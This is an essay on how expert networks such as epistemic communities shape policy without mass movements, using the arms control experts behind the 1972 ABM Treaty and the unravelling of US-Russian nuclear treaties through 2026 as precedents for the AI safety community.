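# Expert networks and policy change without mass movements: the precedents and AI safety

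## What epistemic communities are and how they influence policy

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree about what causes a problem and what governments should do to solve it. Political scientists use the idea to explain how a small number of specialists have sometimes changed policy on arms control, pollution or banking without a mass movement, meaning sustained, organized public participation such as protests, membership groups or voter campaigns. The AI safety network consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and company employees who work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is relevant to them because the network has a small, elite base and depends heavily on expertise and access to officials. Older cases can help determine whether such influence lasts and whether it survives a hostile government or an organized industry.

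### Haas's definition

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, in his terms, is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

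- values, which Haas calls principled beliefs and which give the members a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about how the problem arises, from which they work out what a given policy would achieve;
- standards of evidence, set by the members themselves, for judging claims in their field;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably in the conviction that people will be better off as a result.

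The regulation of whaling, which M. J. Peterson studied in the same special issue, shows how an epistemic community differs from an interest group, a social movement and a profession. Cetologists (scientists who study whales) argued with whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. Suppose new counts had shown that a species thought to be depleted was thriving. Cetologists who had advised a hunting ban because they believed the stock was collapsing would have had to withdraw that advice. The managers, an interest group, would have wanted to hunt regardless of the counts. Campaigners in a social movement who objected to killing whales on principle would still have objected. Marine biologists, as a profession, would have accepted the counts but held no common view on whether anyone should hunt whales.

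Haas treats this readiness to withdraw advice as a mark of a true epistemic community. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011), a handbook chapter that surveys the research, quotes his earlier statement that such experts would "retract their advice or suspend judgement" when faced with anomalous data. He sorts the groups in a policy debate by what their members have in common.

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
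|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

A whole discipline is therefore almost never an epistemic community. Keynesian economists may form one, for example, but the economics profession as a whole does not. Even in the special issue that launched the idea, Haas counted only five of the seven groups as full epistemic communities, and he excluded the bank regulators whom Ethan Kapstein studied. Later writers have been less strict. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's introduction, but few of them check whether a group shares the four elements, and many use the term for any experts who advise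 a government. "Expert network" is the safer term for a group that nobody has checked in this way.

### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas describes a causal sequence from uncertainty to interpretation to institutionalization. It begins when officials do not know what to do, either because they lack information about the situation or because general knowledge is too limited to predict what each option would bring. The growth of the modern state made this common. Haas cites figures showing that 70 independent countries had 850 ministries around 1950, an average of roughly 12 per country, and that 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975, an average of nearly 18. Much of the new work was technical.

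Officials do not always notice the limits of their own understanding, and often seek help only after a crisis. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when newspapers report a scientific finding. According to Haas, a crisis gives experts an opportunity because politicians can no longer tell who their allies will be or which position will keep them in power, and because agencies find that their usual procedures have stopped working.

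Officials at that point want an account of how some physical or social process works and where it leads, which they can't get from raw data alone. Experts can trace cause and effect, warn that a measure in one field will do damage in another, help a government identify its own interests, and draft the policy. Much of their power comes from ruling options out. Haas draws on Herbert Simon's point that organizations rarely compare every option and usually settle for one that is good enough, so whoever draws up the short list has already made much of the decision.

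Haas claims only that experts supply agreed knowledge, which need not be correct. Sometimes governments cannot act until experts agree. For example, scientists long disputed whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. According to Mai'a Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013), governments did not adopt their first international sanitary guidelines until scientists had settled the question in the late 1890s.

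Institutionalization starts when members of the network take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Their beliefs then shape the background papers and the standard answer to the next problem. Organizations seldom reconsider old choices. Haas gives the example of Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to oil tankers. The same inertia tends to keep an expert group in place until a new crisis casts doubt on its advice.

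*Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), the conclusion to the special issue, divides the process into four stages. Experts devise a new policy (innovation), carry it from one country to others (diffusion) and help to get it adopted (selection). Their influence then lasts mainly through the institutions they helped to create (persistence). A network can succeed at the first three stages and fail at the last. If persistence depends on an institution, a government can end the influence by closing the institution. The theory explains how institutions are created much better than it explains what keeps them open.

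### The conditions for influence

Expert communities do not often succeed in changing policy. Haas conceded that earlier research on scientists in American policymaking had found, at best, slight and passing influence. Cross's review of two decades of later studies identifies conditions under which experts do better. Officials are more receptive when an issue is new or complex, when they are unhappy with their existing policy, and when the experts have access to all the top decision makers whose consent matters. Experts have more success setting the initial terms of a debate than swaying the final decision. They persuade more easily with respected numbers than with subjective judgments, and more easily about natural systems than about social ones. They also do better when their aims fit the norms of the institution they are addressing and when they are more united than competing networks.

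Cross adds a further condition to these, internal cohesion, which she thinks earlier scholars neglected because they asked only whether an epistemic community existed and not how strong it was. She proposes four measures of cohesion: how competitively the profession selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, how firmly they hold common norms about procedure and consensus, and how far they identify with one another. One of her examples is the group of senior officers who represent their countries on the European Union's military committee. When a government sends its officer a rigid instruction that contradicts the group's consensus, the officer will often stay away and send a deputy to read the instruction out.

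Cross presents cohesion as a hypothesis for others to test. Her examples cannot show whether it is right, because European ambassadors and generals work inside government and have direct access to decision-makers. A network of outsiders might be just as close-knit and never get a hearing. She is more persuasive in questioning the weight Haas gives to crises. She argues that uncertainty is almost constant in international affairs and so cannot explain much by itself. A crisis may lead a government to call on experts without making it more likely to follow their advice, and those experts may need to have earned their standing before the crisis.

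### Quiet politics and regulatory capture

Most of the research suggests that experts prefer issues with low salience, meaning those that get little attention from the public and the press. Haas reports that informal alliances between officials of different governments weakened as their subjects became salient and drew in senior politicians. He also concludes from John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the postwar economic order that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". But Cross's review includes Claudio Radaelli's finding that experts also gain influence when an issue is both uncertain and politically salient. Both findings could be true if public attention makes politicians ask for advice and also gives them reasons to ignore it.

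In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that organized business also tends to get its way on issues that voters are not following. He called this quiet politics. Companies follow such issues continuously, pay lobbyists to work on them, and know technical details that legislators do not. Expert networks and industries therefore both benefit from public inattention, but an industry usually has more money and staff to take advantage of it. The experts may hardly notice this imbalance while their goals are compatible with the industry's. When the two disagree, experts without a public following have few ways to punish a politician for siding with business.

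In the extreme case, known as regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on companies for its information, and whose staff mostly talk to company specialists, may come to see its task as they do. Capture and expert influence can look similar from outside, since in both a few people with technical knowledge settle a rule that nobody else is watching. Haas's test of anomalous evidence helps to distinguish them, because a captured regulator keeps favouring the industry after the facts have changed. He also argues that organizations are not always captured, since they inherit preferences and habits that give them some independence from outside pressure.

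### Objections to the theory

Critics have asked whether the experts persuade anyone, since a government may choose advisers who already say what it wants to hear and then present its decision as theirs. Haas accepts that leaders sometimes seek advice to legitimate a policy they want for political reasons, and that they can spread the blame if it goes wrong. But he argues that experts brought in to provide legitimacy may still move the policy towards goals the politicians had not intended.

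The reply works where the experts agree. It is weaker where a government can choose among rival groups, and Dunlop describes such cases. Experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence on growth hormones for livestock differently, and each interpretation served to justify a different policy. In South Africa, Jeremy Youde found one community that held the established view of AIDS and a "counter-epistemic community" that understood the disease in a fundamentally different way and proposed radically different policies. Cross also reports Ronald Krebs's criticism that leaders may defer to specialists on the consequences of pollution but seldom on the basic questions of international politics.

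Others doubt that expertise drives experts' advice. Dunlop summarizes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their political leanings and their country. This suggests that shared knowledge isn't the only influence on their advice, though it doesn't show that knowledge has no influence. Haas offers the counterexample of C. Everett Koop, the United States Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. In the special issue, James Sebenius argued that experts often prevail by bargaining with other groups until their natural supporters have grown into a winning coalition, which makes it hard to tell how much their knowledge contributed and how much their allies did. Haas also records the democratic complaint that handing decisions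 to elite specialists reduces the public's access to power, even when the specialists mean well.

The most damaging objection for anyone looking for precedents is the selection problem, because scholars have studied successes far more than failures. Suppose twenty close-knit networks advised uncertain governments and five got their way. A scholar who studied only those five would find cohesion and uncertainty in every case and might conclude that they caused the success, although the fifteen failures had both as well. Some researchers have also chosen cases where conditions favoured experts. Anthony Zito acknowledged that his study of the European Union's acid rain policy was an easy test, because the Union offers experts many points of access.

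Cross suggested that her measures of cohesion could also help explain failed cases, and *When Epistemic Communities Fail* (2017) has since examined failure in *Policy Studies Journal*. Without more such work, experts may misunderstand why they failed. Löblová (2018) observes in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* that people in public health tend to blame their own poor communication when a government ignores them, whereas theories of the policy process offer other explanations.

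### What would show that experts caused a change

Haas calls the necessary research straightforward but painstaking. A researcher has to identify the members of the network and use their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews to establish what they believed. The researcher also has to check when officials adopted the same view, because if they held it before they met the experts, the experts may have supplied only the justification. Records of who drafted what are better evidence than the recollections of participants, who have reasons to exaggerate their own role. Haas recommends looking for names that recur on delegation lists, among the people who wrote background reports and among those who briefed the diplomats.

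The other main method is comparison. If countries with an active network changed policy and similar countries without one did not, the case for expert influence is stronger, though countries with such networks may also be richer or better governed. Haas would also compare policy before, during and after the network's activity. The researcher must then ask which other outcomes were realistic at the time, and whether falling costs, pressure from an ally or an election would explain the decision just as well.

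Applying these tests to a particular case involves asking what the experts did and how far the public took part. Showing what the experts did takes documents, dates and a record of the posts they held, because many people are present when a policy changes and most of them did not cause the change. Public involvement also needs checking, because accounts that credit a handful of specialists can leave out the campaigns or press coverage that made politicians willing to listen. A policy change that happened alongside a large movement is a poor precedent for a field without one.

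A policy is durable if it keeps its legal force, budget and original purpose after the government that made it has left office. Durability may depend heavily on whether the policy is based on a law passed by the legislature, because a successor acting alone can reverse an executive order or a ministerial decision.

Experts who prevailed while companies were indifferent or stood to gain have not yet faced the organized industry opposition that Culpepper describes. When they do, they may need a constituency, meaning people or organizations with a stake in the policy who will defend it. Some policies create these defenders after they take effect, through what political scientists call policy feedback, while others leave the experts to defend them alone.

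## Arms control experts and the ABM Treaty of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It limited the weapons that each could build to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Each country could defend its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, but had to leave the rest of its territory undefended. In 1974 the two governments cut the permitted sites from two to one.

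In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), published in Haas's special issue, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that an American epistemic community developed the idea behind the ABM Treaty, that the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and that the idea then spread to the Soviet Union.

### The case against missile defence

In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists studied nuclear war at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Many of them came to think that a weapon that destroys incoming missiles could be dangerous, even though it seems purely protective. They started from deterrence, the theory that neither side will attack if it expects the other to survive the blow and retaliate.

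Suppose two countries each have 400 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack by either would destroy three-quarters of the other's missiles. Suppose also that either government would consider 100 warheads landing on its cities ruinous. The victim of a surprise attack would still have 100 missiles, just enough to ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks.

Now the second country builds a defence of its cities that can stop 80 warheads. If the first country is attacked, only 20 of its 100 surviving warheads will get through. To be sure of landing 100, it needs 180 survivors, and if only a quarter survive, it needs 720 missiles in all. The defence has given the first country a reason to build 320 more missiles, which in turn gives the second country a reason to enlarge its own force.

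The other danger arises in a crisis. Suppose both countries have the same defence and still have 400 missiles each. A government that waits may face a full attack, in which 320 warheads get through. If it strikes first, its enemy can fire back only 100, and 20 get through. Without defences, either 400 or 100 warheads would land, and both would mean ruin. But if only 20 would land, a frightened government might think it could survive a war by striking first.

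A defence can have these effects even if it doesn't work, because a cautious enemy will plan as if it might. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, gives the example of the Soviet system around Moscow. It had fewer than 100 interceptors, yet it gave the Pentagon an excuse to develop thousands of additional warheads, several to a missile. Because Primack and von Hippel call it an excuse, the Pentagon may have wanted the warheads anyway, so the example only partly supports the theory.

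### From Cambridge to Washington

In the summer of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought many of these people together near Boston for a study of arms control. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, turned its discussions into *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came and reduce the cost of preparing for it. This was different from disarmament, since a country might make war less likely by keeping missiles that could survive an attack and giving up defences against the other side's missiles.

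Many of the experts soon had government posts. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists some of the people who attended a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Jerome Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser, McGeorge Bundy his national security adviser and Abram Chayes the State Department's legal adviser. Walt Rostow succeeded Bundy under President Johnson, and Halperin joined Johnson's Defense Department. Henry Kissinger, who also attended, became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969 and negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador while the official delegations met. The network therefore had a member near the top of government even after the presidency changed parties. But attending a seminar does not prove that someone accepted its conclusions, and Kissinger supported building a missile defence while he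 negotiated limits on it.

Adler describes the community as several factions that had common opponents, and missile defence eventually divided them. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, whose research on surprise attack had helped to found the theory, argued for an ABM system before the Senate in 1969. Donald Brennan, who had edited a leading collection of essays on arms control, also came to favour missile defence. The experts who opposed ABM systems were therefore probably most of the network that had developed the theory, but not all of it.

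For several years the experts had enough influence inside government to stop missile defenses. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, scientific advisers and other officials successfully opposed two large systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. They had an ally in Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, who believed that any attempt to protect cities from a major Soviet attack would only lead Moscow to build more missiles.

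Although the experts had convinced McNamara, the defence secretary, he announced a new system, Sentinel, in September 1967, mainly as a defence against the few missiles that China might soon have. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* puts the planned force at 480 long-range Spartan interceptors and 192 short-range Sprints. Primack and von Hippel attribute the decision to domestic politics, because Johnson expected the Republicans to accuse him in the 1968 election of neglecting the country's defences.

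Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had long advised against ABM systems in private, had expected this and decided to prepare scientists outside government for a public debate. He obtained the Defense Department's permission to use some previously classified material. In March 1968 he and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published the case against Sentinel in *Scientific American*.

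### Pugwash and the Soviet change of view

A treaty also needed Soviet consent. In the early 1960s, the Soviet armed forces planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so an argument about removing the temptation to strike first would have been unfamiliar in Moscow.

The main channel for that argument was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons unofficially. The conferences began with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss security. Rani's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, finds no sign that the meetings produced the idea of limiting ABM systems. The Americans already had the idea when they arrived, and they tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues.

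The fullest account of what followed is *Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in Russian archives and interviewed activists and policymakers on both sides. He concluded that such contacts had at times been crucial in moving Soviet policy in a moderate direction. His best evidence on missile defence concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who appears to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued at a Pugwash conference for limiting ABM systems while a Soviet military official argued against it, and political leaders learned of the dispute. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American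 study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

The evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds is therefore fairly strong. It is harder to document whether they influenced Leonid Brezhnev and the few others who decided Soviet policy. Evangelista points out that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. But Rani finds very little direct evidence that Soviet scientists used this access to argue against ABM systems. According to 1994 interview notes on the website Russian Peace and Democracy, Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope.

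Evangelista found a draft report from September 1972 in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who took part in Pugwash. In it, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, including the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention. The report shows that a well-placed Soviet scientist claimed this influence at the time. But he was describing his own movement's achievements to his superiors, and he credited it with a part in most of the major arms agreements of the previous decade.

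### How far the public was involved

The dispute over missile defence involved the American public as well as a few dozen experts and the officials they knew. The public had already played a part in one nuclear treaty.

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, organized rallies and newspaper advertisements, and in November 1961 Women Strike for Peace held marches in dozens of American cities. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963.

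The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed them underground, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to inspect for underground explosions. The ban removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it, almost all of them underground, while the protests shrank.

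The public had shown much less interest in ABM systems. *Time* magazine's 1969 article *The ABM* noted that people had discussed the weapon for years without much passion until the Army began choosing sites. In November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey, and eight were near major cities. The Spartan missile had a range of about 400 miles, so it did not need to be there. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, the main advantage of city sites was that the Pentagon could later expand the system into a defence against the Soviet Union, an option several senior officials wanted to keep.

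Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, saw what this implied and wrote to Bethe about it. He then wrote to newspapers and city officials elsewhere to find out where the other bases would go. In Seattle the Army wanted Fort Lawton, an old base inside the city that residents expected to become a park. Local scientists briefed the mayor and helped a coalition that included the Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. In December 1968 the Army agreed to move the site to Bainbridge Island, where residents also objected.

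In Chicago the scientists started the campaign themselves. John Erskine, a physicist at the government's Argonne National Laboratory, read in his local paper that missiles were coming to the western suburbs. He and his colleagues studied the subject for two weeks and then contacted friends in the press. The story appeared on 15 November 1968 under two-inch headlines, and Erskine's phone rang constantly when he got home that evening. The Army was considering the town dump in the suburb of Westchester as a site. At a meeting there, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people voted against it.

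The Army next chose Libertyville, north of Chicago. A witness told a 1969 U.S. congressional hearing that an Army colonel had conceded that missiles about 125 miles away in Wisconsin would protect Chicago just as well. Daniel Fink, one of the Pentagon officials behind the city sites, later admitted, "I just didn't foresee the outcry of the cities."

The Army had already started building a Sentinel site near Boston. *Sharpner's Pond Sentinel ABM Site*, a history on GlobalSecurity.org, describes a meeting at Reading High School on 29 January 1969 that drew more than 1,000 people in a blizzard. Two days later Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, to criticize Sentinel. On 6 February Laird ordered a review, as Congress threatened to cut off the money. On 14 March President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile fields far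 from the big cities. Nixon had taken office in January, so he could drop his predecessor's plan with little political damage, but the dates suggest that the protests hurried him.

Primack and von Hippel favoured this kind of activism and may exaggerate the scientists' part in it. Still, the scientists provided technical arguments that the Army found hard to answer, and the residents' support gave them political weight they had not gained from years of private advice. Most of the scientists opposed the whole system, while many residents just did not want it nearby. The same sort of people had accepted nuclear missiles elsewhere. According to the National Park Service, the Air Force met virtually no organized local opposition when it put intercontinental missiles on the Great Plains.

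The dispute reached its height in the Senate that summer, although the move to remote sites should have ended it if the residents had been the only opposition. The Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7. In a dispatch that the University of Toronto has published, Canada's ambassador reported that the minority would file a dissenting report, for the first time that most observers could remember. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, shows that support for limiting the ABM programme rose and then slipped back.

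| Date | Amendment before the Senate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Delay spending on an ABM system until July 1969 | 34 | 52 |
| 6 August 1969 | Stop Safeguard but allow research on other systems | 50 | 50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Stop deployment but allow research | 49 | 51 |
| 12 August 1970 | Remove $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites | 47 | 52 |

The first of the two 1969 amendments tied, which was enough to defeat it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. *Time*'s *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* describes the bargaining that brought the opponents so close. Senator Margaret Chase Smith had proposed a ban on both research and deployment, which lost by 11 votes to 89. The other opponents then persuaded her to offer the narrower version that tied.

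Not all the senators who voted with the experts' side shared their theory. Edmund Muskie said in the Congressional Record that a credible ABM system might well be possible, but he objected to building one too early. According to a news report from the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, opponents mainly argued that the system would fail technically, cost several times the Pentagon's estimate and harm the prospects for a treaty.

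*Time* later wrote, in *Shelving the Safeguard*, that only the Vietnam War had stirred stronger popular feeling than the ABM in the late 1960s. The campaign was mostly local and at its most intense for less than a year, so it was smaller and shorter than the movement against fallout. But it was still too large for the ABM Treaty to be credited to experts alone.

### Cost, technical doubts and national interests

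Both governments also had reasons to limit missile defence that had little to do with the experts' theory. ABM systems were expensive and might not work. By 1972 the Soviet leaders had seen projects fail and had received pessimistic assessments. If they no longer expected a useful defence, they gave up almost nothing by signing. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, that enough optimism remained in Moscow for the scientists' arguments to matter. She still counts the treaty as a major success for unofficial diplomacy, and a reader of her study objected that this seems inconsistent with her uncertainty about the scientists' influence.

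The wider political situation also favoured an agreement. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in intercontinental missiles, so it could accept limits without accepting inferiority. Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. The Senate had nearly cancelled Nixon's defence system, so he had good reason to trade it away while it still had bargaining value. But according to the U.S. Army, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush called the ABM system a "catalyst" for the agreement, meaning that the programme had helped bring the Soviets to terms. Rush and the protesters could both be right if the programme gave Moscow a reason to negotiate and the opposition gave Nixon a reason to settle.

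Arms manufacturers still had plenty of work after the treaty, because the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The treaty therefore did not test whether the experts could defeat a determined industry. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The two dissenters called it immoral to give up an available means of protecting the population.

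These other explanations account poorly for the treaty's terms. A government that only wanted to save money could have cancelled its own system without asking for anything in return. The treaty instead treated each side's defence as a threat to the other and prohibited a defence of the whole country. It allowed each side to protect a missile field, which also fits the theory, because missiles that can survive an attack strengthen deterrence. Allowing each side to defend its capital fits less well, and was probably a concession to the system Moscow already had. The Soviet government used the experts' reasoning in public and in private talks, though perhaps partly because the Americans would understand it. It is therefore hard to explain the treaty's terms without the experts' contribution, even if Soviet leaders had other reasons for accepting them.

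The experts' theory explains the treaty's date much less well. American experts had developed the theory's main elements by the early 1960s, and the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was sympathetic to it by late 1964, more than seven years before the treaty. President Johnson had hoped to open talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August prevented it, and the talks began only in November 1969. By then the Soviet Union was close to nuclear parity with the United States, and the Senate had come within a vote of stopping Safeguard, the American ABM system. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

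## The loss of the nuclear arms treaties, 1999–2026

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, thirty years after signing it. By then Congress had closed the federal agency that specialized in arms control, and the Senate had rejected a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Three more agreements ended between 2019 and 2026. The last, New START, had capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy, and no treaty has replaced it.

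| Date | Agreement or agency | Purpose | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1999 | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Advised the president and helped to negotiate treaties | An act of Congress merged it into the State Department |
| 13 October 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Would have banned all nuclear explosions | The Senate refused its consent |
| 13 June 2002 | ABM Treaty | Limited missile defences | President George W. Bush gave six months' notice |
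| 2 August 2019 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | President Trump gave six months' notice |
| 22 November 2020 | Open Skies Treaty | Let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another | President Trump gave six months' notice; Russia left in December 2021, and the other members stayed |
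| 5 February 2026 | New START | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | The treaty expired |

### The Senate's rejection of the test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have extended the partial ban of 1963 to underground tests. President Clinton signed it in 1996, but it needed 67 Senate votes and got 48. Only four Republicans supported it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a government news report from the day of the vote. Leading members of both parties had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but their compromise failed hours beforehand. Dannheisser (1999) noted in *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* that this was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement negotiated by the executive branch.

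The treaty failed despite eminent support, and senators could find expert grounds for voting either way. Vice President Al Gore listed the president's whole national security team and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as supporters in a statement published by the State Department's International Information Programs (1999). But six former defence secretaries wrote to the Senate against the treaty, and the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories would not guarantee that they could maintain the arsenal indefinitely without tests.

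Just before the vote, Senator Joseph Biden told his colleagues that more was at stake than testing: "It is about ending the regime of arms control" (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). He asked whether a defeat would leave any chance of amending the ABM Treaty or bringing into effect START II, a further agreement to cut long-range weapons. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

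The United States nevertheless kept to the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992. A *Congressional Report* (1999) from International Information Programs found that Republicans who had just voted against the treaty still wanted the moratorium to continue. The moratorium therefore had support in both parties, but because no treaty backed it, a president who wanted to resume testing would not have had to withdraw from one.

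### Why leaving takes fewer people than joining

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent before the president can ratify a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The other government must also agree, and usually its parliament must too. The constitution does not mention withdrawal, and presidents have claimed the power to withdraw without asking the Senate. Most arms control treaties make withdrawal easy by letting any member leave on a few months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

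Opponents of withdrawal have had little success in stopping it. After Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued him, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to notify it 120 days before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the law was unconstitutional.

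A treaty therefore survives only if its supporters prevail under every president. If each new president had a one-in-four chance of deciding to leave, the treaty would have about a 24% chance (0.75^5) of surviving five presidents. Joe Biden criticized the Open Skies withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration decided in 2021 not to rejoin.

New START expired without either country giving notice of withdrawal. It ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. After that, only a new treaty could have kept the limits legally binding, and it would again have needed 67 votes in the Senate. New START had received 71 in 2010, after President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The laboratories and factories that received the money had a lasting interest in the weapons programme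 but much less interest in the treaty.

Congress had created the arms control agency by ordinary statute in 1961, which protected it better for a time because no president could abolish it alone. President Nixon cut its budget and removed many of its senior staff in 1973, but it survived for another quarter of a century. It closed only after Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had campaigned for years to merge it into the State Department. Clinton accepted the plan in 1997, in the month when he needed Helms to let the Senate vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons.

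### What happened to the treaties' supporters

In the early 1980s a mass movement supported arms control. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal was simple enough for a town meeting to vote on, and it led to the Nuclear Freeze campaign. In June 1982 between several hundred thousand and a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn voters approved the Freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

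The Senate rejected the resolution, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the Freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Reagan had meanwhile softened his language about the Soviet Union, and his negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev produced the INF Treaty in 1987. As in 1963, a partial agreement removed much of the alarm that had kept people protesting. In 1987, the Freeze campaign merged with SANE, the older movement against nuclear tests. When the Cold War ended, most of its remaining supporters turned to other things, so the senators who voted in 1999 faced no comparable movement.

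Americans still approved of the treaties but paid them little attention, so a senator could vote against one at little political risk. In a June 1999 poll that supporters often quoted, 82% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the test ban. Yet surveys from around 2000 found that most Americans wrongly believed the country already had a defence against long-range missiles. Gore used the Senate's vote against the treaty in a campaign advertisement, but the test ban played little part in the 2000 election, and he lost to a candidate who opposed it.

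The experts also lost their base inside government. By law, the arms control agency's director had been the president's principal adviser on arms control, and its staff could make the case for an agreement when the Pentagon objected. After the merger, an under secretary of state took over most of this work. In 2001 Bush gave the post to John Bolton, who wanted the United States to leave the ABM Treaty and helped bring that about. Bolton was Trump's national security adviser when the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, who held Bolton's former State Department post, defended the end of New START. Haas expected institutions to preserve the beliefs of the experts who staffed them, but here a new president could appoint people who believed the opposite.

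American foundations had paid for much of the research and advocacy on nuclear weapons, but after the Cold War several cut back or moved to other subjects. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its departure came too late to have caused any of the treaty withdrawals, but it left fewer people to argue for a successor to New START.

Advocates of missile defence built a network of their own. It grew partly out of the Senate fight of 1969, when Albert Wohlstetter and his allies recruited two graduate students, Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, to help argue for an ABM system. The Heritage Foundation and other conservative research groups later argued for missile defence, and Republicans put it in their 1994 election programme. Wolfowitz was deputy defence secretary when Bush withdrew from the ABM treaty.

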